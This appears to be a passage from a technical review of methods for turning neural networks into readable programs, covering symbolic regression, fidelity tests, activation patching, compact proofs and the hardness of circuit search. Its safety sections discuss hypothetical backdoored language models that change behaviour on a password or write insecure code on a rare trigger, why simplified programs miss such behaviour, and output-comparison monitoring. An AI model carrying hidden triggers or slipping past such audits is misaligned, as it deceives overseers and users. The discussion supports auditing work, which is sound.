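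In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a 109-million-parameter transformer with no such built-in structure. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it further to output the force on a planet, then applied symbolic regression to its force predictions, using the two masses and the distance as variables. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, they repeated the procedure with a very simple model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

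Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal heuristics instead of a single law. The strange formulas are probably not those heuristics. Symbolic regression always returns a formula. All five formulas describe the force predictions of one network, so their disagreement suggests that no short formula in these variables fits the predictions well. The formulas also describe the network after further training on a new task, which may have changed the network.

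The network might still have had a compact method that does not involve forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on a simplified version of the problem and checked which quantities they could calculate as weighted sums of the activations. When a network was given only the last two positions, they could recover the force with an R² of 0.999. When it was given 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could recover the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The networks given 100 positions also made better predictions. A network that fits an ellipse to past positions and continues the curve does not need to calculate the force, so a search for a force law would miss its method.

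Tests that detect a quantity in a network do not show that the network uses it. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found that better estimates of physical quantities inside a model did not automatically make its long-range forecasts more reliable.

### SymTorch

Tan and colleagues' software, SymTorch, applies the procedure to any component of a network written in PyTorch, a common programming framework. It records the component's inputs and outputs, runs PySR separately for each output number, and replaces the component with the formulas the user chooses. The usual training methods still work on the hybrid model, so the rest of the network can adapt to the formulas.

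When a network's inputs have clear meanings, the formulas can be easy to read. Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten data points to predict the temperature at position x and time t, with a penalty for violating the heat equation. The extracted formula was sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t), close to the exact solution, sin(πx)·e^(−1.974t). This result did not come from the data alone, because the training penalty had already supplied the form of the physical law.

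Another experiment used the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. Tan and colleagues mixed its three variables into ten. They trained a network to compress the ten numbers to three, predict their rates of change with an MLP and convert the result back, then replaced the MLP with three formulas. On later points of the path used for training, the squared error rose from 8.2 to 15.7. But over 200 paths from random starting points, the network with formulas was considerably more accurate than the original.

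The formulas are hard to recognise, as a comparison of one of them with one of the original equations shows:

```
Original:   rate_x = 10*(y - x)
Extracted:  rate_b = a*(-0.34*b - 4.46) - (b + 0.53)*(0.01*c**2 - 16.31) + 8.72*c
```

The three coordinates learned in training were each a mixture of x, y and z, and the MLP had learned the dynamics only approximately.

SymTorch can also fit a formula to a whole network's behaviour near a single input, using a method called SLIME. For a network that predicts Californian house prices, one such formula was

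```
price = -0.36*rooms + 1.43*income/occupants
```

with the price in standardised units and the other figures describing a typical household in the district. Anyone can read this, but it fits badly. Its R² was −0.17, which is worse than always giving the average prediction for that neighbourhood of inputs. Tan and colleagues tested ten inputs from two datasets with numerical outputs. SLIME had a higher R² than LIME, an established method that fits linear formulas, on all ten, yet its R² was below zero on four of them.

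### Replacing layers of a language model

In their largest experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. Each MLP takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many for symbolic regression, so they compressed both lists with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the weighted combinations of numbers, called principal components, that vary most over a sample of text. They kept 32 components for the input and 8 for the output. They then used PySR to fit one equation for each output component, with the 32 input components as the available variables.

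In the hybrid model, a replaced layer converts its input to 32 components, evaluates the eight equations and converts the results back to 1,536 numbers. The original MLP has about 41 million weights, while the two conversions use about 61,000 parameters and the equations add very few.

The researchers replaced each layer on its own to see how much damage this did, then replaced several at once, starting with the layers whose replacement did the least damage. They measured damage by perplexity (10.79 for the unmodified model on the test text) and speed by throughput, the number of tokens processed per second. For comparison, they also tested a model that skipped the MLPs entirely and one that compressed the inputs and outputs with PCA but kept the full MLPs. The second saved no computation, but it measured the harm done by compression alone.

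| Layers replaced | Added perplexity: equations | Added perplexity: compression only | Added perplexity: skipping | Throughput gain: equations | Throughput gain: skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.973 | 1.004 | 1.289 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 3.415 | 4.274 | 4.555 | 12.6% | 13.2% |
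| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% | 30.5% |

Replacing the MLPs in one to seven layers with equations raises throughput by roughly 2% to 19%. Replacing four raises throughput by 9.8% and cuts memory use by 10.7%, while adding no more than 3 points of perplexity. Skipping the same layers is slightly faster still, so the speedup comes from removing the MLPs, and the equations only reduce the added perplexity. Skipping one layer adds 0.565 to perplexity, while replacing it with equations adds 0.444, about a fifth less. For up to seven layers, the equations reduce the increase by between a fifth and a third, so by this measure they miss most of what the layers contributed.

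*SymTorch* is inconsistent about how the equations compare with compression alone. It says in one place that the two raise perplexity by nearly the same amount at most settings, and in another that the equations are clearly better. The figures in its appendix show that the two are almost equal when up to three layers are replaced, and that the equations raise perplexity clearly less when four or more are replaced. Compression therefore explains nearly all of the increase when only a few layers are replaced. Tan and colleagues do not explain how the equations can do better than the compressed layers they approximate. One possibility is that the equations are less sensitive to distorted inputs from earlier replaced layers.

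Some layers were harder to replace than others. Replacing a single layer added between 0.44 and 1.26 to perplexity for 25 of the 28 layers. For the second layer, compression alone added 4.8, but the equations added 1,982, which made the model useless.

Tan and colleagues also state that the hybrids with one to seven replaced layers offer the best trade-offs between speed and perplexity among open models of similar size, but their measurements support this only for up to four layers. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a smaller model from Meta, has the same perplexity as the hybrid with five replaced layers, 14.21, and is 14% faster. It beats the hybrids with six and seven on both measures. Perplexities of models that split text into different tokens are not strictly comparable, however. Tan and colleagues also measured speed on existing text with a standard form of caching switched off, so the gains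 might differ for a chatbot that writes one token at a time.

### Equations without named variables

The equations in the Qwen hybrid are fully explicit, but each variable is a weighted sum of 1,536 activations, chosen because it varies a lot rather than because it represents anything. A reader learns as little from an equation that multiplies component 7 by component 19 as from Olah's `y = x + 5` with x and y undefined. Tan and colleagues evaluated the equations by perplexity, speed and memory, and did not try to interpret them. In their experiment, turning part of a network into formulas made it measurably more efficient without making it readable.

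Formulas extracted from a network can be both accurate and open to checking when people give the network's parts meanings before training. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (Seabourne and Cicirello, 2026) describes a network with separate outputs for a machine's inertia, potential energy and friction. The researchers trained it on data from a six-jointed industrial robot arm and extracted a formula for each quantity. The formulas remained highly accurate and took less computation than the network. An engineer can check the friction formula against what is already known about the robot, but there is no such independent knowledge about an unlabelled component of a language model's layer.

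### Formulas for a language model's arithmetic

Tan and colleagues also applied symbolic regression to the answers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on four arithmetic tasks. They asked the model questions such as "What is 484*726=?", extracted the final number from its reply and fitted a formula to the results. For multiplication, PySR recommended

```
answer = x1*(x0 + 1/(1.66 - 31.3*sin(x0)))
```

This formula gives about 351,219 for 484 × 726, while the correct product is 351,384. PySR had also found the simple formula `x0*x1`, but its scoring rule ranked the longer one higher. Tan and colleagues infer that the model usually multiplies correctly and makes some systematic errors.

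The description of the method as a way to recover the model's computation goes too far. The formula contains a sine term, but this is no reason to believe that the model calculates the sine of 484. The sine of a whole number changes irregularly from one number to the next, so including it probably helped the formula match a few scattered mistakes. Even a perfect fit with `x0*x1` would not reveal the mechanism, because the same formula describes the results of a pocket calculator and of a child doing long multiplication. The formula also leaves out the step-by-step working that the model sometimes included in its replies.

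The formula for counting the 1s in a string of six binary digits does not describe the model's outputs well. It uses only the first four digits, and for the string 000101 it gives about −2.5, which is unlikely to have been the model's answer.

The particle experiments provide better evidence about mechanism, because the researchers fitted formulas to one part of the network, the edge model, and could compare its outputs with the true forces. This let them identify where the network calculates the force (or the acceleration). They did not explain how the edge model calculates it, which in Tan and colleagues' version takes three layers of 300 units each.

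## Testing whether the program matches the network

The simplest way to test an extracted program is to run it and the network on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Harder tests use unfamiliar kinds of input or intervene on the network's intermediate steps. A proof that the two match is the strongest evidence, but so far researchers have proved this only for small networks or narrow sets of inputs. A program can pass an intervention test on familiar inputs and still fail on unfamiliar ones, so the tests can't be strictly ranked.

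### Agreement on sampled inputs

Suppose the program and the network agree on n inputs drawn at random. They may still differ elsewhere, but probably not often. If they differ on a share p of all inputs, the chance of seeing no mismatch in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The upper bound on p is therefore the solution of

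```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n * ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) = -2.996
p ≈ 3/n        # ln(1 - p) is close to -p when p is small
```

If the program and the network agree on every test, about 3,000 tests are enough to bound the mismatch rate at one in a thousand with 95% confidence, and about three million are enough to bound it at one in a million. A single mismatch among n tests raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

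Test sets are often much smaller than this. When Weiss and colleagues' readable automaton matched a network on all 2,000 test strings, the bound on the error rate was 0.15%, so the two could still disagree on many strings like `aca11`. Lee and colleagues tried every possible input and found errors on only about one in 8,000. A random sample of 2,000 would have missed all of these errors about 78% of the time.

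If a program makes no mistakes on n random test inputs, its error rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, provided nobody used those inputs to build or choose the program. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, searched a language model the size of GPT-2 for a circuit that picks the right closing bracket. One circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it. If those had been fresh tests, the bound on its error rate would have been about 1.2%, but on 256 new prompts it made nine mistakes, or 3.5%. If someone tests a million candidate programs on the same n inputs and keeps one that passes, the bound rises to about 17/n, because any of the million could have passed by luck.

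Even three million fresh tests bound the mismatch rate only for inputs from the source the tester sampled. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) defines "probabilistic fidelity" as the probability that the program and the network agree on an input drawn from a stated distribution, so a different distribution can give a different figure for the same program. For instance, the code `x1 != x2` matches the small exclusive-or network on every pair of bits, so a tester who samples only bits will never discover its errors on fractions.

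The same could happen with a language model that behaves differently when a prompt contains a certain password. If the password never occurs in the sampled text, the mismatch rate on that text is zero, but it may be 100% for a user who knows the password and includes it in their prompts.

### Agreement on shifted inputs

A tester can also choose inputs that differ systematically from those used to extract the program. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this with simplified versions of transformers. (Friedman had also worked on the Transformer Programs described earlier.) They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested how well the networks predicted closing brackets. Then they simplified the attention head in the second layer, which finds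 the bracket that needs closing, in three ways:

- They reduced the head's queries and keys to the few dimensions that vary most.
- They replaced each query and key with the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres, much as earlier researchers had clustered the hidden states of recurrent networks.
- They made the head attend only to the position with the highest score.

The simplified network, reduced to four dimensions, made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of familiar nesting patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The clustered version also matched the original less well on new patterns. The remaining dimensions encoded coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed on unfamiliar strings.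 Even a version with eight dimensions often failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

By contrast, the simplified version that attended to a single position matched the original on both familiar and new patterns, but not on strings nested more deeply than in training. On those strings, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version slightly more accurate, so someone who studied the simplified version would have overestimated the network's accuracy. A program may therefore match a network on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

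Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the transformers on Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified networks matched it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. For one head, apparently an induction head, the match rate on such names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no noticeable gap.

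These networks were small, and the researchers simplified single heads instead of extracting complete programs. Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment directly. Cranmer and colleagues' formula for dark matter is independent evidence of the same problem, because it was also far more accurate on unfamiliar data than the network it was extracted from.

### Interventions on intermediate steps

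Researchers use activation patching to test whether a program follows the same steps as the network. They run the network on one input, save some of its activations and copy them into a run on another input. If the program correctly describes what those activations represent, the output should change as the program predicts.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with adding two-digit numbers. The proposed program adds the ones digits, sets a variable `carry` to 1 if the result is above 9, and adds `carry` to the sum of the tens digits.

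| Run | Carry | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 1 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | 0 | 29 |
| 27 + 64, with the carry from 18 + 11 | 0 | 81 |

If a researcher has correctly found where a network stores the carry, copying the activations there from the second run into the first should make the network answer 81. Causal abstraction generalises this test. It counts a program as equivalent to a network if every such swap has the same effect on both. In practice, researchers try a sample of swaps and report how often the outputs agree, a figure called interchange intervention accuracy.

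A variable is often spread over many units. To find it, researchers train an "alignment map", an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They then swap one or more coordinates and convert the result back. A common method, distributed alignment search, restricts the map to rotations.

The test is worthless unless the map between the network's activations and the program's variables is restricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then recognise the input and move the activations to wherever they will produce the required output, so the map computes the answer instead of the network. The researchers tried this on language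 models with random weights, which cannot do any useful task. Interchange intervention accuracy still reached 100% on completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to".

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose one direction in a model's activations separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model does not use gender to choose the verb form, but a linear map can combine the two directions into one coordinate. Swapping this coordinate between "the man" and "the woman" then makes the model favour "are" over "is", as if it had learned that women take plural verbs. The researchers produced this effect in a language model with one billion parameters.

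Sutter and colleagues also found a more plausible variable of this kind, an apparent carry in Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model. Rotations had not revealed a carry there, but a slightly more flexible map revealed two directions that controlled the tens digit as the program predicts. Deleting both directions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The small drop is strong evidence that the model hardly needs the supposed carry to add, but it is not proof because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

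Researchers disagree about how serious such problems are. Makelov and colleagues (2023) described similar "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the 2023 study trained and evaluated its interventions. Deletion avoids part of this dispute because it tests directly whether the network needs the variable, while a successful swap shows only that people can use the variable to control the network.

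### Several programs for one network, several networks for one program

More than one program can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough that they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly. When they described each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", they found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit. They also started with two candidate programs and looked for their variables in the network. Both programs fitted, and 159 ways of placing their variables gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

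The task may inflate the number of circuits, because exclusive or has only four combinations of inputs and many different gates fit the data. The count also includes some circuits with superfluous units. But the median number of circuit descriptions rose with network size, from 38 when the hidden layers had two units to 910,000 when they had five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but neither this nor preferring the simplest explanation left a single candidate.

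Méloux and colleagues point out that people could accept several explanations as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. This is reasonable if the explanations are programs that agree on every input, but if they agree only on the tested inputs, an auditor cannot tell which to trust on the rest. Running all the programs on new inputs would at least show where they disagree, and therefore which inputs to test on the network next.

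Networks with different weights and designs can implement the same program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without having to identify it. The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect the task. If both networks use the same algorithm, each should resemble the other as closely as it resembles its own variants. The score is 1 if the two are indistinguishable in this respect and 0 if each network always resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other network.

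The researchers first tried the method on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting, and made 100 networks from each program. Pairs of networks made from the same program scored high, while pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01. They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them, which fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

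If the method proves reliable, researchers could extract a program from a small model and apply it to a larger one that uses the same algorithm. They would still need to know which parts of each model don't affect the task, so a mistake about the circuit could invalidate the comparison.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a network to prove how accurate it is over all possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The program `max(a, b, c, d)` is always right on this task, so a proof that a network is at least 95% accurate also proves that the program matches the network on at least 95% of inputs.

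The researchers found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They used different amounts of this explanation in different proofs:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
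| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation to avoid checking most of these too | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the way attention averages its inputs to cover far fewer cases. For example, the network must be right on the input 50, 12, 31, 7 if it is right on every input that contains 50, ends in 7 and fills the other places with 50, 7 and at most one of 12 and 31. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which saves more work but lowers the bound.

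Each proof assumes the worst case for whatever its explanation leaves out, so the bound from a poor explanation is low but still valid. The researchers compared networks using proofs of the same length. These proofs treated the attention scores as depending only on the size of each number, and the proved accuracy tended to be higher for networks that fitted this description more closely. A better explanation can therefore give either a shorter proof or a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity.

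The worst-case assumptions become a serious problem when errors pass through several steps. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried replacing each with a simpler one. The actual errors were small, but assuming they combined in the worst way gave an error bound orders of magnitude too high, and the proof no longer guaranteed any useful accuracy. In a network with many layers, errors could accumulate much further. The researchers suggest estimating typical behavior instead of proving a worst-case bound. ARC, which funded their work, takes this approach in its own research.

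### Proofs of equivalence on a bounded domain

A solver is software that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It can compare a program with a network on a stated set of inputs. The user asks for an input in that set on which the two differ, and the solver either returns one or proves that none exists.

Somani used a solver to check whether a short program matched a network's circuit for choosing the closing quotation mark. The program had matched all the examples used to create it. To make the comparison manageable, Somani fitted a small stand-in network to the circuit's decisions and had the solver compare the program with the stand-in. The solver found an input, `! " !`, for which the circuit and the stand-in both chose a single quotation mark but the program chose a double one. A program for a bracket task passed the same check.

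Proving anything about a circuit in the GPT-2-sized model was harder. The first bracket circuit made nine mistakes on new prompts, and Somani repeated the search with more data. The second made one mistake on 256 new prompts. The third got all 512 new prompts right, but only by including all 144 of the model's attention heads. A much smaller circuit for quotation marks made one mistake.

Somani then changed the model to make a proof possible. He replaced the attention of selected heads with short programs, froze the rest of the model and retrained only the weights attached to those programs. The final circuit needs only one early MLP and one such head. An exact calculation proved in 67 seconds that the circuit chooses the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in the set. The proof also covers disturbances of up to 0.01 in each of the circuit's final activations, a continuous range that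 nobody could test case by case. Without disturbances, running the circuit on each prompt would have established nearly as much.

The proof covers only the modified model, those 1,280 prompts and the choice between two quotation marks. A solver found a mistake on an input outside that set. The original model also has another way to do the task, which the verified program does not show. When Somani disabled the two heads first selected for the circuit, the original model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

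### What the residual means for safety

Simplification tends to discard rare behaviour first, and rare behaviour is often what an auditor is looking for. Suppose a model writes insecure code only when a request mentions a particular company, and one request in 100,000 does. A program that omits this behaviour loses at most 0.001 percentage points of fidelity, so any method that trades fidelity for brevity will probably leave it out. Huang and colleagues' threshold of a 90% match would allow mismatches on 10,000 times as many inputs.

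Methods that keep the dimensions with the most variation may have the same bias. Friedman and colleagues suggest that networks may represent rare features more weakly, so that simplification removes them even when they matter for unfamiliar inputs. They also cite earlier work on compressed image classifiers, which lost accuracy mostly on certain images that people also tended to find difficult.

A simplified program that contains nothing dangerous is weak evidence that the network is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point about stand-ins such as transcoders. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the stand-in, the model may still have one, because the two can compute the same output in different ways. A stand-in can also contain circuits that the model lacks, so an auditor might raise a false alarm.

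One reply is that people can measure the residual and monitor it during use. If the program and the network both run on every request, the system can compare their outputs and, when they differ, withhold the answer or refer it to a person. This works for any input and requires no assumption about the input distribution. It would catch the insecure code as long as the program itself wrote secure code.

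Comparing the program's outputs with the network's may turn up too many mismatches to investigate. If the two agree on 99% of requests and the system handles a million a day, people would have to look into 10,000 mismatches daily, most of them probably harmless. The comparison also requires a program that produces the system's complete output, but the programs extracted from language models cover only parts of the computation.

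Researchers can directly measure the error of a stand-in for a single part of the network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated guaranteed limits on this error for a region of activations around a sentence, including those produced by replacing words with synonyms. In GPT-2, the errors grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubted the stand-ins still allowed meaningful interpretations. Retraining the stand-in for one layer to make it easier to verify lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90%.

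Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. Part of this instability may come from the model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases. The method also checks only one layer at a time, because current verification tools cannot handle the whole model.

A small error in the activations may still have a large effect on the output, as it did when the bracket networks lost dimensions that varied little. A monitor could test for this by running the model again with the stand-in and comparing the two outputs.

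## Why large models are hard to translate

Nobody has yet turned a whole large language model into a program that people can read. This may be because no short program behaves like the model, or because finding one would take too much computation. More computing power would help with the search, but it can't shorten a program that has to be long. Researchers might also find the right program but have no way to confirm that it is right, which would make it of little use to an auditor.

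### Algorithms, facts and heuristics

A program can be much shorter than the list of its outputs only if the outputs follow a pattern. One line of code can add any two numbers because the same rule covers every case. The birthplaces of a million people follow no such rule. If each person is equally likely to have been born in any of 1,000 towns, recording one birthplace takes about 10 bits, and no program much shorter than 10 million bits can reproduce them all. Language models have memorised many facts of this kind. People could look up and correct entries in an explicit table of these facts, but they couldn't read it the way they read an algorithm.

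Much of what a model does may lie between the two, in overlapping rules of thumb that each cover some cases. Arithmetic is a good place to look for them, because a short program for the task certainly exists but the model may not use one.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". It focused on Llama 3 8B, which represents any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 units in each of these layers, 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough to get most answers right.

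The researchers then plotted how strongly each unit responded to every pair of numbers, and many plots showed simple patterns. One unit responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other units respond to properties such as the first number being even. An automatic procedure compared the prompts that activated each unit most with those that fit a given rule, and counted an overlap of more than 60% as a match. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 most important units matched at least one rule.

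A simplified example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose three units respond to 226 − 68. One raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and the third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three rules, so it gets the highest score, although no single unit determines the answer.

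When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the units for one rule, accuracy on the prompts that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, disabling the 25 most relevant units per layer for each prompt reduced accuracy almost to zero. These results are strong evidence that the models rely on these units. The evidence for the rules themselves is weaker, because the researchers chose the categories by eye and other descriptions could also fit, given an overlap of only 60%. They acknowledge that people tend to impose their own abstractions on a model.

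To predict Llama's mistakes, a program would need the strength of each rule as well as the list of rules. Nikankin and colleagues found that the prompts the model got wrong had more relevant units on average than the ones it got right, but these units gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The four operators together have more than 7,000 important units, so a program that kept them all would be explicit but very long.

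In 2025 Anthropic researchers found a similar mixture in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how it adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. As a program, this would be:

```
rough  = estimate(a, b)
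last   = (a % 10 + b % 10) % 10      # from a memorised table
answer = the number nearest to rough that ends in last
```

Most of the difficulty is in `estimate`. If the estimate is off by more than 5, the answer is wrong, so a program that reproduced the model's mistakes would need all the overlapping features that produce the estimate. One of these features responds to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60.

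The program also doesn't specify when the model uses it. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model was predicting the minute at which an observation ended, and in academic citations, where it was calculating a journal's year of publication from its volume number. The researchers could not fully explain how the model detects that such texts call for addition. Asking the model didn't help much, because it described the method taught in schools (adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens) instead of the one they had traced.

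All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do arithmetic differently. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that models that read numbers digit by digit might use something closer to the school method. Other researchers have found compact algorithms in small networks trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). But even small networks can be hard to turn into readable programs. ARC's 432-parameter network in AlgZoo, for example, remains unexplained.

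### The cost of finding the program

Even when a network computes something simple, people have to find the simple program among a vast number of candidates. Huang and colleagues had to prune a small transformer before they could expand it into an exact translation, which ran to 16 million lines. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) asks when such a search is fast, and in particular when extracting a program from a trained network is easier than learning it from data.

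In the simplest case, a network takes 100 yes-or-no features as input, but its output depends on only five of them. Theorists conjecture that learning such a function from noisy examples takes on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, operations. Someone who has the trained network can instead choose two inputs that give different outputs, change half of the differing features in one to match the other, and see whether the output changes. Repeating this on the half that contains a relevant feature finds one of the five in at most seven runs. Once all five are known, 32 more runs give the output for every combination of their values.

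Decision trees are harder. If people can only query the network, finding the tree is NP-hard in general. Boix-Adserà proves that it becomes feasible for someone who can also see the activations, under three assumptions:

- The network computes the same function as some small decision tree.
- For every path that starts at the tree's root, some weighted sum of the network's activations equals 1 if the input passes all the tests on the path and 0 otherwise. The weights in this sum must not be too large.
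- All inputs are equally likely, or else the tree is shallow.

The running time then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm first builds candidate paths one test at a time. For a candidate such as "x3 and not x8", it fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether the condition holds. If the fit is poor, it drops the candidate. Otherwise, it tries adding each possible further test. Boix-Adserà proves that activations of limited size can represent only a limited number of such conditions, so the number of surviving candidates stays manageable. The algorithm then assembles the surviving paths into the tree that agrees with the network most often.

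Boix-Adserà tested this on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 inputs. For trees of depth 5, there are about 2.5 billion possible paths, of which the algorithm examined about 540,000. The trees it recovered were right on essentially all inputs in four cases out of five, and on 97% in the other. When it examined only about 8,000 paths, the trees were right on 69% to 81% of inputs.

The networks had learned from small decision trees, so the first assumption held by design. It probably fails for a language model's arithmetic, since thousands of overlapping heuristics are unlikely to amount to a small tree. Many studies have found that weighted sums of activations can represent meaningful features, but the theorem requires such a sum to represent every path in the tree. Boix-Adserà does not expect arbitrary networks to reduce to simpler models, but he hopes the same approach, finding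 the features first and then building a program from them, will work for richer kinds of program.

Without such assumptions, the search can be much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses the search for circuits in MLPs. In one version of the problem, the searcher is given a network, a single input and a size limit, and must find a set of units within the limit that gives the same output on its own. A network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ sets to choose from. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. It remains hard for shallow networks, and even when a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable.

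If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is even harder. Even checking a proposed circuit would require ruling out a mismatch on every input. Friedman and colleagues found that simplified models can match a network on a test set and then fail on unfamiliar inputs, and Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty is part of the reason.

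An easier problem is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one unit known to be essential. For a single input, a researcher can delete units one by one until the output changes, then restore the last one. The remaining circuit gives the original output and needs that last unit, but it may include many others that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a common circuit-finding tool, which also deletes components one at a time, solves this easier problem. That would explain why its circuits are often useful without being minimal.

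These results concern the worst case, but trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, as Boix-Adserà's did. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible in principle but doubt it, based on the experiments so far. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can work on every network, because people could deliberately build networks that hide what they compute.

### Recognising a correct program

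Even when someone has found a program that may match a network, there may be no general way to check that it does. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) study recurrent ReLU networks and finite automata that assign a weight to every string. They prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a network and such an automaton agree on all strings.

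The proof relies on the fact that such a network can store any amount of information in the digits of a single number, so it can simulate any computer program. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that behaves like a one-state automaton as long as the simulated program keeps running, and differently once it stops. Anyone who could always tell whether the network matches the automaton could also tell whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. An algorithm can decide whether the two match on all strings up to a certain length, but this takes exponential time in the worst case.

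Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so the impossibility proof does not apply to them directly. A network with 50 hidden numbers of 16 bits each has at most 2⁸⁰⁰ hidden states, which a computer could go through in principle but not in practice. Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that for networks with limited precision, even estimating the largest disagreement on strings of bounded length is NP-hard. Completed proofs, such as those of Gross and colleagues, avoid this difficulty by covering small networks with structure that the proof can use.

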